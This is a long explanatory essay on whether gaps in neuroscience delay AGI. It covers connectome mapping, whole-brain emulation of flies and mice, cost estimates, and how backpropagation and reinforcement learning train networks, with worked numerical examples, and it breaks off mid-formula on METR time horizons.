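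Two circuits can fire identically despite having different internal settings, so a recording of the firing cannot show which settings an animal has. Zanichelli and colleagues report the same difficulty with whole-brain models, and recommend disturbing the neurons as well as recording them. Averaging across animals doesn't solve the problem either. If one animal makes the rhythm with a strong synapse and a weak current, and another with a weak synapse and a strong current, a model with the average strength of each may not make the rhythm.

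The result is encouraging for an engineer who wants a machine that produces the rhythm, because a great many settings work and the engineer doesn't have to find the one that a particular lobster uses. Marder's findings therefore make brains harder to explain and to copy faithfully, but they don't make their functions harder to reproduce.

### Missing data or missing ideas

Zanichelli and colleagues mostly describe a shortage of data. Per Roland, a neuroscientist at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* (2023) that the field has a good account of molecules and cells but no theory of how neurons act together. He mainly blames an overreliance on ideas borrowed from psychology, engineering and physics, such as "gain" and "oscillation", rather than a lack of data or methods. These ideas, he says, describe other systems and have no clear link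 to anything measurable in a brain.

He gives examples of what current models lack. A mammal's brain is always active, even when the animal is asleep or has nothing to respond to. The detailed models of the cerebral cortex that he reviews are active only while researchers feed in a signal or noise. Most network models also leave out what happens in dendrites. A dendrite can stay electrically excited for up to a few seconds, and its synapses can change, without the neuron firing. Up to 40% of neurons may not fire at all during an experiment, but they could still be taking part.

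If Roland is right, the argument for a late AGI is stronger in one way, because funding produces data more reliably than it produces ideas. But the delay is also harder to estimate, since a new concept could take five years or 80. Roland describes the paper as his personal selection from many discussions with colleagues, and others in the field put more weight on measurement. He does agree with Jonas and Kording that more data alone will not produce an explanation.

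### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected progress to be slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, so that understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more". Kurzweil's forecasts relied on exponential growth, above all in computing. Allen and Greaves replied that scientific insight doesn't grow that way, and in their essay *The Singularity Isn’t Near* they said that his timetable would need "a massive acceleration" in understanding every facet of the brain. They also compared a map of the brain to a drawing of a bird's anatomy, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. Even with a complete drawing, nobody could simulate flight without knowing how the bird's parts work together.

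Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. Allen cited only a 2001 article and, Kurzweil said, did not answer his actual arguments. One of those arguments is that the instructions for growing a brain have to fit into a person's DNA, which holds far less information than a full list of the brain's connections would. Much of the brain's apparent complexity must then come from repeating and varying a smaller design, and that design is what engineers would need.

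The biologist PZ Myers had attacked the genome argument a year earlier. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), he objected that Kurzweil never explained how anyone would do the reverse engineering. Myers saw "a long hard slog ahead" in physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development. His objection about method is a good one, because short instructions can be very hard to interpret, and DNA builds a brain only through proteins, cells and years of growth. But he did not show that the underlying design is large.

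The complexity brake slows brain science. It slows AI too only if AI has to wait for brain science. Allen and Greaves's bird analogy doesn't establish whether it does, since designers built aircraft without simulating a bird.

### Whether engineers have to understand the brain

Some critics rejected that premise at once. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. The microprocessor supports this argument, but the worm shows its limits, because the scans left out too much. Copying a brain may not require a theory of it, but it does require knowing what each kind of part does, which is also unknown.

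*The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience*, an article from the American research company Galois, calls middle-level theories of the brain essential to AGI. These theories would explain how circuits carry out a particular mental function, connecting detailed knowledge of single neurons with rough maps of whole regions. The article suggests that the lack of such theories for language, complex reasoning and explicit memory may limit AI most. But it also concedes that AGI might come from networks with little resemblance to a brain, just as the people who built cars did not study horses.

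Events since then give this view mixed support. Neuroscientists still have no accepted theory of how circuits produce language, but GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing without one. Its zero for storing new long-term memories is closer to what the article would predict, though it is unclear whether the lack of a neuroscientific theory is what held engineers up.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, explain how people can build something they don't understand. Timothy Lillicrap worked at DeepMind, and Kording is the neuroscientist who analysed the microprocessor. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and its makers can inspect every one and still not be able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. The makers do understand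 the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), learning rule, loss function and training data that produced the network.

They explain this by arguing that some skills can't be compressed into a few rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, despite centuries of instructional books. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle would let anyone work out either fact. A brain or network has to learn such facts from the world one at a time, and will end up about as complicated as the facts themselves.

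Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the same holds for brains. An adult brain's connections store a lifetime of such facts, so there may be no short explanation of them. The brain's starting state should be simpler. Human DNA holds at most about six billion bits (roughly 750 megabytes), much of it repetitive, and most of its roughly 20,000 genes serve other functions. This is a more careful version of Kurzweil's genome argument, because it applies the limit only to what people inherit, not to what they learn. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists stop asking how the brain works and ask "how it learns to work".

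Their observation about artificial networks has held up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, copy and alter everything inside a language model, yet those who study its workings have little agreement on an overall framework. Engineers made language models far more capable during those six years, so at least up to that level of ability, they did not need to understand how an intelligent system works on the inside. A defender of the premise can still say that the last stretch to AGI will require this understanding, but would need a separate argument to show it.

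Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, applies similar reasoning to the brain. He thinks the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are impossible to untangle in practice, though he doesn't rule out that scientists will eventually explain them all. But he argues that if a circuit is useful, people can work out what it does and write code that does the same. For example, a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code, even though the mechanism behind the rhythm of a lobster's stomach is extremely complicated.

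Byrnes also argues that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than those of a tiny worm's nervous system, though he doesn't mean that the human brain is simpler. Human intelligence is a recognisable set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, so researchers know what they are trying to explain. To explain everything about the worm, they would have to decide whether each quirk of each neuron is just a side effect or helps the worm survive, perhaps in a situation that arises once in many generations. Byrnes thinks that neuroscientists who say it will take centuries to understand the brain often mean an explanation that complete, and he agrees that it would take that long. Finding a learning procedure good enough to copy is a much smaller job, which he guesses could take a few decades.

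His case relies heavily on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, being a fairly uniform learning machine. He is less confident that older regions, which he thinks supply people's innate drives, have a simple explanation. He also admits that his sense of how much researchers already know about the neocortex is a gut feeling that many better-informed people don't share.

### The brain's own learning rule

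Lillicrap, Kording and Byrnes all advise looking for the way the brain learns, but a neuroscientist can rightly reply that nobody knows that either. Engineers write the learning rule for an artificial network, whereas researchers have to discover the brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues count the rules by which synapses change among the unsettled questions even for emulation.

When a person misses a catch, the error depended on a huge number of synapses, and the brain must somehow change the ones responsible. Backpropagation solves this for artificial networks by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Neuroscientists know that synapses often strengthen when the cells on both sides are active at about the same time, but this local rule alone provides no obvious signal of whether a given synapse helped or hurt. They have proposed several ways the brain could get that information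 to its synapses, but haven't agreed on one. Roland's point about dendrites makes the answer harder to find, because if synapses can change while the neuron stays silent, a researcher who records only spikes will miss some of the learning.

The other items on Lillicrap and Kording's list are also uncertain. The brain's architecture is only partly mapped, and nobody has found its loss functions. Adam Marblestone suspects it has many, but it may have none. Lillicrap and Kording's advice replaces an enormous unknown with a smaller one, but it doesn't show that the smaller one will be quick to find, and Byrnes's estimate of a few decades could easily be too short.

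The reply refutes the claim that engineers will soon build AGI by copying how the brain learns, but not the claim that they might build it with a different way of learning. Machine learning already has a learning rule that works, and engineers can use it without knowing whether synapses follow the same rule.

Even if engineers don't need to understand the brain to build AGI, the other three claims still support some conclusions. An emulated human brain is probably a long way off, and so perhaps is any design that depends on knowing how the brain learns. The brain therefore offers no quick alternative if machine learning stalls. But these claims can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because how long neuroscience will take is no guide to how long machine learning will take. Without a theory of intelligence, nobody can measure how far today's systems fall short, which undermines a confident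 forecast of 2125 as much as one of 2028.

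## How a whole brain is simulated, and how far the work has come

Supporters of brain emulation think a good enough copy of a brain would be intelligent even if neuroscientists don't understand how the brain works. A brain is a physical object, and each of its cells responds only to its surroundings and its own internal state. If a computer held an accurate description of every cell and connection, along with the rules by which each one changes from moment to moment, applying those rules repeatedly should produce whatever the brain produces, including thought. Sandberg and Bostrom described this approach in their 2008 roadmap, when it was still largely theoretical.

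Brain emulation is appealing because a human brain already has general intelligence, so the only doubt is whether the copy is accurate enough. Nobody can be sure that training a network will ever produce general intelligence. A three-page summary of the 2025 report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), compares AI to glass crystals, which imitate the sparkle of a diamond, and brain emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. But AGI in the cognitive sense depends on what a system can do, so a good enough imitation would count too. The case for emulation is stronger for other purposes, such as studying how brain diseases arise. Some supporters also hope that AI built like a brain would be easier to align with human values.

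To simulate a brain, researchers record its activity while it is alive, map its wiring after death, and build a model from both. They don't yet know how accurate the model has to be, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect to find out only by building models and seeing where they fail.

### Recording activity

Modellers use some recordings to set the unknown numbers in a model, and hold others back to check the result.

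Hospital methods such as functional MRI cover the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons. To record single neurons, researchers mostly use calcium imaging. They alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires an electrical spike. They then film the glow through a microscope. This can cover a very large number of neurons, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons close to the probe. Voltage imaging is a newer method in which the glow follows the cell's voltage directly. It could eventually combine wide coverage with precise timing, but the signals are faint and the recordings short.

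Recordings alone don't show what causes what. If two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can test this by using light to control neurons, a method called optogenetics, as Randi's team did with the worm.

### Mapping the wiring

Mapping requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses. Software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, so people have to proofread the result.

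Better software has greatly reduced this labour. When a team first imaged a complete adult fly brain, in 2018, it traced 120 neurons as a demonstration, at an average of 11.2 hours each. A 2020 project took an estimated 50 to 100 person-years of proofreading to reconstruct about 22,000 fly neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading about 140,000 neurons for the 2024 map of the whole fly brain took 33 person-years, which is less than half an hour per neuron.

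Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. Expansion microscopy may help. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and they can label particular proteins with coloured markers. Nobody has yet used the method to map the wiring of an entire brain.

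### Modelling a neuron

The simplest model in common use for neurons that spike is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a kind of point neuron. Its voltage V follows this equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V_rest is the cell's voltage when it receives no input, I is the current flowing in from other neurons, and R is the resistance of the cell's membrane. The product RI is the voltage by which the current would eventually raise the cell above rest, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the cell gets there. Without input, V drifts back to V_rest, and this drift is the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, passes it on to the connected neurons and resets V. *A neural algorithm for Drosophila linear and nonlinear decision-making* uses the equation in this form, with the resting voltage set to zero, to simulate how a fly chooses between two visual patterns.

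Take a neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 7 millivolts above rest, and give it a steady input worth 10 millivolts. Starting from rest, its voltage rises as

V − V_rest = 10 (1 − e^(−t/20))

where t is the time in milliseconds. The neuron fires when the right-hand side reaches 7, so e^(−t/20) must equal 0.3, which gives t = 20 ln(10/3), or about 24 milliseconds. It then resets and starts again, and so fires roughly 40 times a second. With an input of 20 millivolts it would fire after about 9 milliseconds. With an input of 6 it would never fire, because the voltage would level off below the threshold. A whole-brain simulation repeats this calculation for every neuron in tiny steps of time, and the spikes of each neuron become the input of others.

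More detailed models divide a neuron into compartments, so one branch of a dendrite can be active while another is quiet. They may also use the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track how ion channels open and close, so the spike results from the flow of ions instead of a rule the programmer wrote. Other models let synapses strengthen or weaken with use.

More detailed neuron models take more computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes from 0.3 million FLOP per second for a point neuron to 4 million for a neuron with five compartments (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Such estimates are still unsettled. Their original figure for a whole mouse brain was around 0.1 petaFLOP (100 trillion FLOP) per second, but the later online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP per second, at least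 50 times as much. Missing data are often a bigger problem than computing, because every extra compartment and channel adds numbers that researchers have to measure or guess.

### A model of the fly's brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested how much a wiring diagram can explain with very little else. They modelled 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the time constant and threshold in the example above.

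The simulation's wiring came from the 2024 fly connectome. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, the researchers used software that predicts from electron microscope images which neurotransmitter a synapse releases. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate. They treated all others as excitatory, including neurons that release dopamine or serotonin, whose real effects are more complicated.

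The researchers set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by 0.275 millivolts, the only value they tuned. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar sensors fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron used in feeding fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. With these settings, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses at once, so most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

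Every neuron in the model has the same electrical properties and fires only when it receives input. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger and the shapes of the cells, and its connections never change.

Most of the tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. In the simulation, switching on the sugar sensors made MN9 fire. That proves little by itself, since the researchers had tuned the model to do it. But MN9 always responded with the real connection strengths, and in only one of 100 runs when the researchers randomly shuffled them.

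Next they compared the model with living flies. They switched on 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, in the simulation and then with light in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger MN9, and ten of them made flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four caused some extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%. Guessing "nothing" every time would have scored 87%, because 92 types did nothing in real flies. The model's more impressive result was finding ten of the 14 active types with only one false alarm.

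The model predicted that a little-known group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, suppresses feeding unless the sugar signal is strong, and experiments confirmed this. The result was surprising because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The team also simulated how flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Although the wiring diagram might suggest that both groups would activate this neuron, the model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would do so strongly, apparently because the other group also excites neurons that inhibit it. Recordings from flies also showed a strong effect from only one group, but nobody has tested the explanation.

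Altogether, 91% of 164 predictions matched the experiments, or 84% excluding the 106 cell types. When the tuned number was raised or lowered by 30%, 85% to 88% of all predictions still matched, so the result did not depend on choosing exactly the right value. It depended more on the researchers' assumption about glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When they assumed that it excites, the model no longer showed bitter tastes or Ir94e neurons suppressing feeding.

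The model failed to predict that stimulating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model starts silent, so there is nothing to inhibit. The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model lacks.

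Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming partly because other researchers had already studied the circuits behind them closely. Both are short reactions to a known sensation, whereas automated video analysis has distinguished more than 100 behavioural states in flies. The model's 91% accuracy therefore applies to these reactions, not to everything a fly does. Still, it shows that wiring and a rough guess at whether each neuron excites or inhibits others can be enough to predict some reflexes, which is more than many critics of connectomes would have expected.

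### Zebrafish, flies, mice and people

Progress beyond the worm is uneven. The table gives the state of recording and mapping in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Brain | Neurons | Recording of single neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | The top third of the brain, 8 to 12 times a second | Complete |
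| Mouse | About 70 million | Up to 1 million in the cortex, twice a second | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | Very small areas, in patients | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully proofread |

Researchers can film nearly the whole brain of a zebrafish larva because the larva is transparent, but they have not finished mapping its wiring. They have finished a wiring map for the fly, but air-filled tubes in the fly's brain scatter light, which makes it hard to film deep neurons individually. Researchers have recorded images of the whole fly brain 28 times a second, but not sharply enough to distinguish individual cells.

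The most useful data would combine a recording of brain activity with a wiring map from the same animal. The ZAPBench dataset contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish larva, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring map of the same fish in about a year. Another group has used voltage imaging to film 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larva more than 200 times a second, which is fast enough to detect spikes, but it has presented data from only one fish.

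Without a finished map, most fish models cover one behaviour or circuit. One team built a simulated larva, and then a robot, that use vision to hold their position in moving water, as real larvae do. Their controller represents the average activity of groups of neurons rather than individual cells. Another team mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and used the wiring to predict how different groups of cells respond to eye position. The predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish.

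In mice, a consortium called MICrONS recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, about 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. The mapped human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Researchers have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as the human brain, but they did so to test computers, and the simulations used simplified cells and were not based on a map of any person's wiring.

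### What a connectome would cost

Mapping the worm cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030, and gives threshold budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Dividing these budgets by the number of neurons gives the cost per neuron needed to meet them, which is about $14 for a mouse and a little over $1 for a human. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion.

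Even the current price may not apply to mammals. Judging by the volumes and neuron counts that Zanichelli and colleagues give, a mouse brain contains about eight times as much tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish's, and a human brain about 18 times as much. Mammalian neurons also have longer and more complicated branches, which makes proofreading harder. If the price reaches $1 per fish neuron, a human neuron could still cost several times more.

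### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer part of the brain, on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute led the work. The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It continues a line of detailed cortical simulations that includes the Blue Brain Project. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each in effect a separate computer, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN.

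This model is far more detailed than the fly's. Arkhipov told the news site GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. The computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. He called that quite impressive, since much smaller simulations of this kind often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thought the machine could also simulate a macaque's whole brain, which has about six billion neurons.

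The team showed that a computer could run a model of this size. The simulated cortex was in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, so it was not seeing anything or performing a task. Its connections do not change with experience, it has no neuromodulators, and it represents the senses only crudely. The team built the model from databases of cell types and of connections between areas. Since nobody has mapped more than a small piece of a mouse's cortex synapse by synapse, the model cannot reproduce any particular mouse's wiring. It also covers only about a seventh of the neurons in a mouse's brain. Arkhipov stressed that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

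The fly model has much cruder neurons than the Fugaku simulation, but it uses a real wiring diagram and its makers could check it against living flies, so it is the more encouraging sign of progress toward emulation. The Fugaku simulation mainly shows that a lack of computing power need not prevent detailed models of a mouse's cortex.

### What the wiring leaves out

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* names a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to emulating a brain. Funding and better microscopes should make wiring maps cheaper, but these maps lack three things that a working copy of a brain needs.

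Wiring maps don't give the strength of a synapse. Shiu and colleagues assumed that every synapse has the same strength, but the real effect depends on receptors and other molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss. Researchers can sometimes find the missing values by training the model. Lappalainen and others modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, using connections from wiring maps, and trained the unknown settings until the network could detect movement in film clips. The trained model reproduced several known properties of real neurons. This method works when researchers already know what a circuit does, as they do for motion detection, but nobody could write a similar training goal for most of a human brain.

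The maps also do not show neuromodulation. In mice, researchers have sensors for about a dozen signalling chemicals or chemical families, including dopamine, serotonin and oxytocin, but chemical analyses have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides.

The rules of learning are missing too. An electron microscope images preserved tissue, which can no longer change, so the images cannot show how a synapse would respond to experience. Both the fly model and the Fugaku simulation therefore have fixed connections. A human emulation with this limitation might hold a conversation but probably couldn't remember it the next day.

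More recording could supply much of this for small animals, but probably not for mammals. A living brain has to survive the recording, and light does not reach far into it, whereas preserved tissue can be stored for years until it is imaged. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and then to apply this to mammals. This will work only if the relationship is similar enough across species. The worm may be a poor guide, since many of its neurons don't fire spikes.

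Pospisil and others propose using a wiring map to make the experiments manageable in flies. A brain of 140,000 neurons has almost 20 billion possible one-way links, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so a team could concentrate on about two million. The shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which was often untrue in the worm.

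### Before or after AGI

People who work on emulation expect to emulate small brains fairly soon and a human brain much later. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of a larval zebrafish or a fly, and "likely a few decades" for a human. According to the 2025 summary, emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

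These hopes come from people who want the field to grow. The summary lists projects for donors to fund, and Shiu, a co-author of the report, holds shares in Eon Systems, which later built a virtual fly. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were less optimistic. Their median date for a human brain was 2125, though they were judging a stricter test.

In the later edition's summary of their minimum requirements for emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues accept point neurons and no longer mention changing connections or neuromodulators. However, they raised the share of an animal's neurons needed for a "whole brain" from 90% to 95%. The fly model, with about 91%, would meet only the old threshold. A team could meet the easier standard in three to eight years with a simulated fly that cannot learn.

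The practitioners' dates imply that AGI will come before a human emulation, though they don't make the comparison in their reports. The estimate of a few decades for emulation, counted from 2026, means about 2050 or later, whereas Hassabis, Marblestone and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave dates between 2028 and 2042 for AGI or something like it. The order could reverse if machine learning stalled for long enough, but a stall might delay emulation too, because mapping already depends on machine learning to trace neurons. If AGI comes first, it could speed up tracing and modelling, but laboratories would still have to slice and photograph the tissue and record from living animals.

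## The case that machine learning does not need the brain

Machine learning uses none of the measurements that brain simulation depends on, so its supporters conclude that gaps in neuroscience need not delay AGI. Training can produce a working procedure that nobody designed or can explain, as Lillicrap and Kording noted about networks that recognise objects.

People who hold this view claim only that ignorance of the brain is not the obstacle to AGI. They need not think AGI is close, because machine learning could still run short of data, computing power or good ways to score what a system does.

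### One training step

The smallest possible network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. Suppose that w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct answer, or target, is 3. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low. A common loss function is half the square of the error:

loss = ½ (output − target)² = ½ (1 − 3)² = 2

To reduce the loss, the algorithm has to know which way to move w. It calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w increases:

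gradient = (output − target) × input = (1 − 3) × 2 = −4

The gradient is negative, so a larger w means a smaller loss. The algorithm multiplies the gradient by a small number that the engineer has chosen, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.1:

new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9

The output is now 1.8 and the loss is ½ (1.8 − 3)² = 0.72. A second step raises w to 1.14 and cuts the loss to about 0.26. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so w approaches 1.5, where the output is exactly 3.

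With a learning rate of 0.6, the first step would overshoot to w = 2.9, the loss would rise to 3.92, and every further step would increase it.

### From one weight to billions

Most networks have many layers, and a weight in an early layer affects the output only through the weights after it. Suppose a second weight, v, starts at 1 and multiplies the first result to give the output. The output is still 1 and the error still −2. The gradient for v is the error times the number that v multiplied, or −2 × 1 = −2. To find the gradient for w, the algorithm multiplies the error by v and then by the input, which gives −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. With the same learning rate, v becomes 1.2, w becomes 0.9 and the output rises to 2.16. Backpropagation repeats this calculation layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

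In a large language model, the input is text divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.69 when p is 50%.

At each step, the algorithm averages the loss over a large batch of text, finds a gradient for each of the network's billions of weights, and moves every weight slightly, just as it moved w from 0.5 to 0.9. Testing the weights one at a time would require running the network billions of times per step. Backpropagation finds all the gradients with roughly as much computation as two extra runs, which makes training on this scale possible.

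Predicting text well takes many other skills. A network that has to continue "17 × 24 =" will have a lower loss if its weights can carry out multiplication, and one that has to continue a legal argument will do better if it can follow the argument. Training changes the weights in ways that improve the predictions, and some of those changes amount to useful procedures that no engineer wrote.

Nothing guarantees this outcome, because each step only adjusts the weights to reduce the error from their current values. Engineers found by trying that large networks end up with such good solutions, but researchers have no complete theory of why.

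### What reinforcement learning adds

A network that only predicts text learns to write what people would write, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead rewards it for correct answers. In a typical version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program checks the answers. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and each of those earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts scored 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

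The weights still change by small steps along a gradient, but the model is no longer copying an example. It can come to rely on methods that were rare or absent in its training text if they earn reward. It must succeed occasionally at the start, because if all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Training on text first makes early successes much more likely.

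### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical argument for this approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He saw the same sequence repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Meanwhile, computing became cheaper, and a more general method that could use a great deal of it overtook those programs.

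His examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from images replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

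Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that engineers should therefore build in only the methods a machine needs to discover them, mainly search and learning.

*What cognitive science can learn from AI* adds that small experiments can mislead because a larger and richer set of experiences can fundamentally change what a system learns and how well it handles new cases. The best solution to a toy problem may therefore work poorly at full scale, and a design that handles many tasks together may be quite different from the best design for each.

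Sutton's history does not settle whether machine learning needs neuroscience. The losing programs mostly contained people's ideas about chess, speech or vision, not findings about neurons. They show that engineers should not build what people know into programs, but a discovery about how brains learn would be a general method of the kind Sutton recommends. Even the winning programs had some built-in structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. He also chose his four examples himself, and the pattern depends on computing getting steadily cheaper.

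Sutton does not think large language models are the lesson's next success either. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that in normal use it gets no signal about whether it did the right thing.

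Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, since it already gets some answers right. Sutton granted that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this was because researchers became locked into it. The reinforcement learning that companies now apply to language models directly tests this disagreement, and so far it has produced large gains on problems with checkable answers.

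If Sutton is right, today's leading systems take the wrong approach, but the right one is still machine learning. He wants to learn from animals, and told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He meant understanding how a squirrel learns by trial and error, which psychologists study by watching behaviour, so a map of its neurons would not be necessary.

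### Aircraft that do not flap

The history of aircraft partly supports the familiar comparison with AI. Many early inventors tried to build flapping machines. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley separated two jobs that a bird's wing does at once, holding the bird up and driving it forward. A fixed wing could do the first and an engine the second. Engineers have since built aircraft far larger and faster than any bird.

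Artificial networks leave out a lot of biology, but engineers can often make up for simpler parts by using more of them. Galois, for example, points to evidence that a single neuron can solve the "exclusive or" problem, which is to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One standard artificial unit cannot do this, but three can.

The comparison has limits, because designers did have to work out how much lift a wing would produce:

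lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × C

where C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Orville and Wilbur Wright found that their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect. They built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wings, and used the results to design a better glider. They also took an idea from birds. Wilbur noticed that buzzards keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built a wing that twisted.

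Machine learning has no equivalent of the lift equation, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903 using measured lift coefficients, and physicists worked out most of the theory that explains those values around and after that time. The brothers could compare designs in a wind tunnel without fully understanding why one was better, and researchers can use a loss function to compare neural networks in the same way.

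A more serious difference is that everyone could agree on whether an aircraft had flown, but people do not agree on when a machine is generally intelligent, and a loss function measures only what its designers thought to include. Aircraft also still cannot land on a twig or live on insects, as birds can. That doesn't matter for carrying passengers, but engineers who want AGI cannot ignore the cognitive tasks that turn out to be difficult.

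### What trained systems could do by late 2026

The most widely cited measure of progress is the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the systems a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long people take over the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The usual calculation assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

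chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

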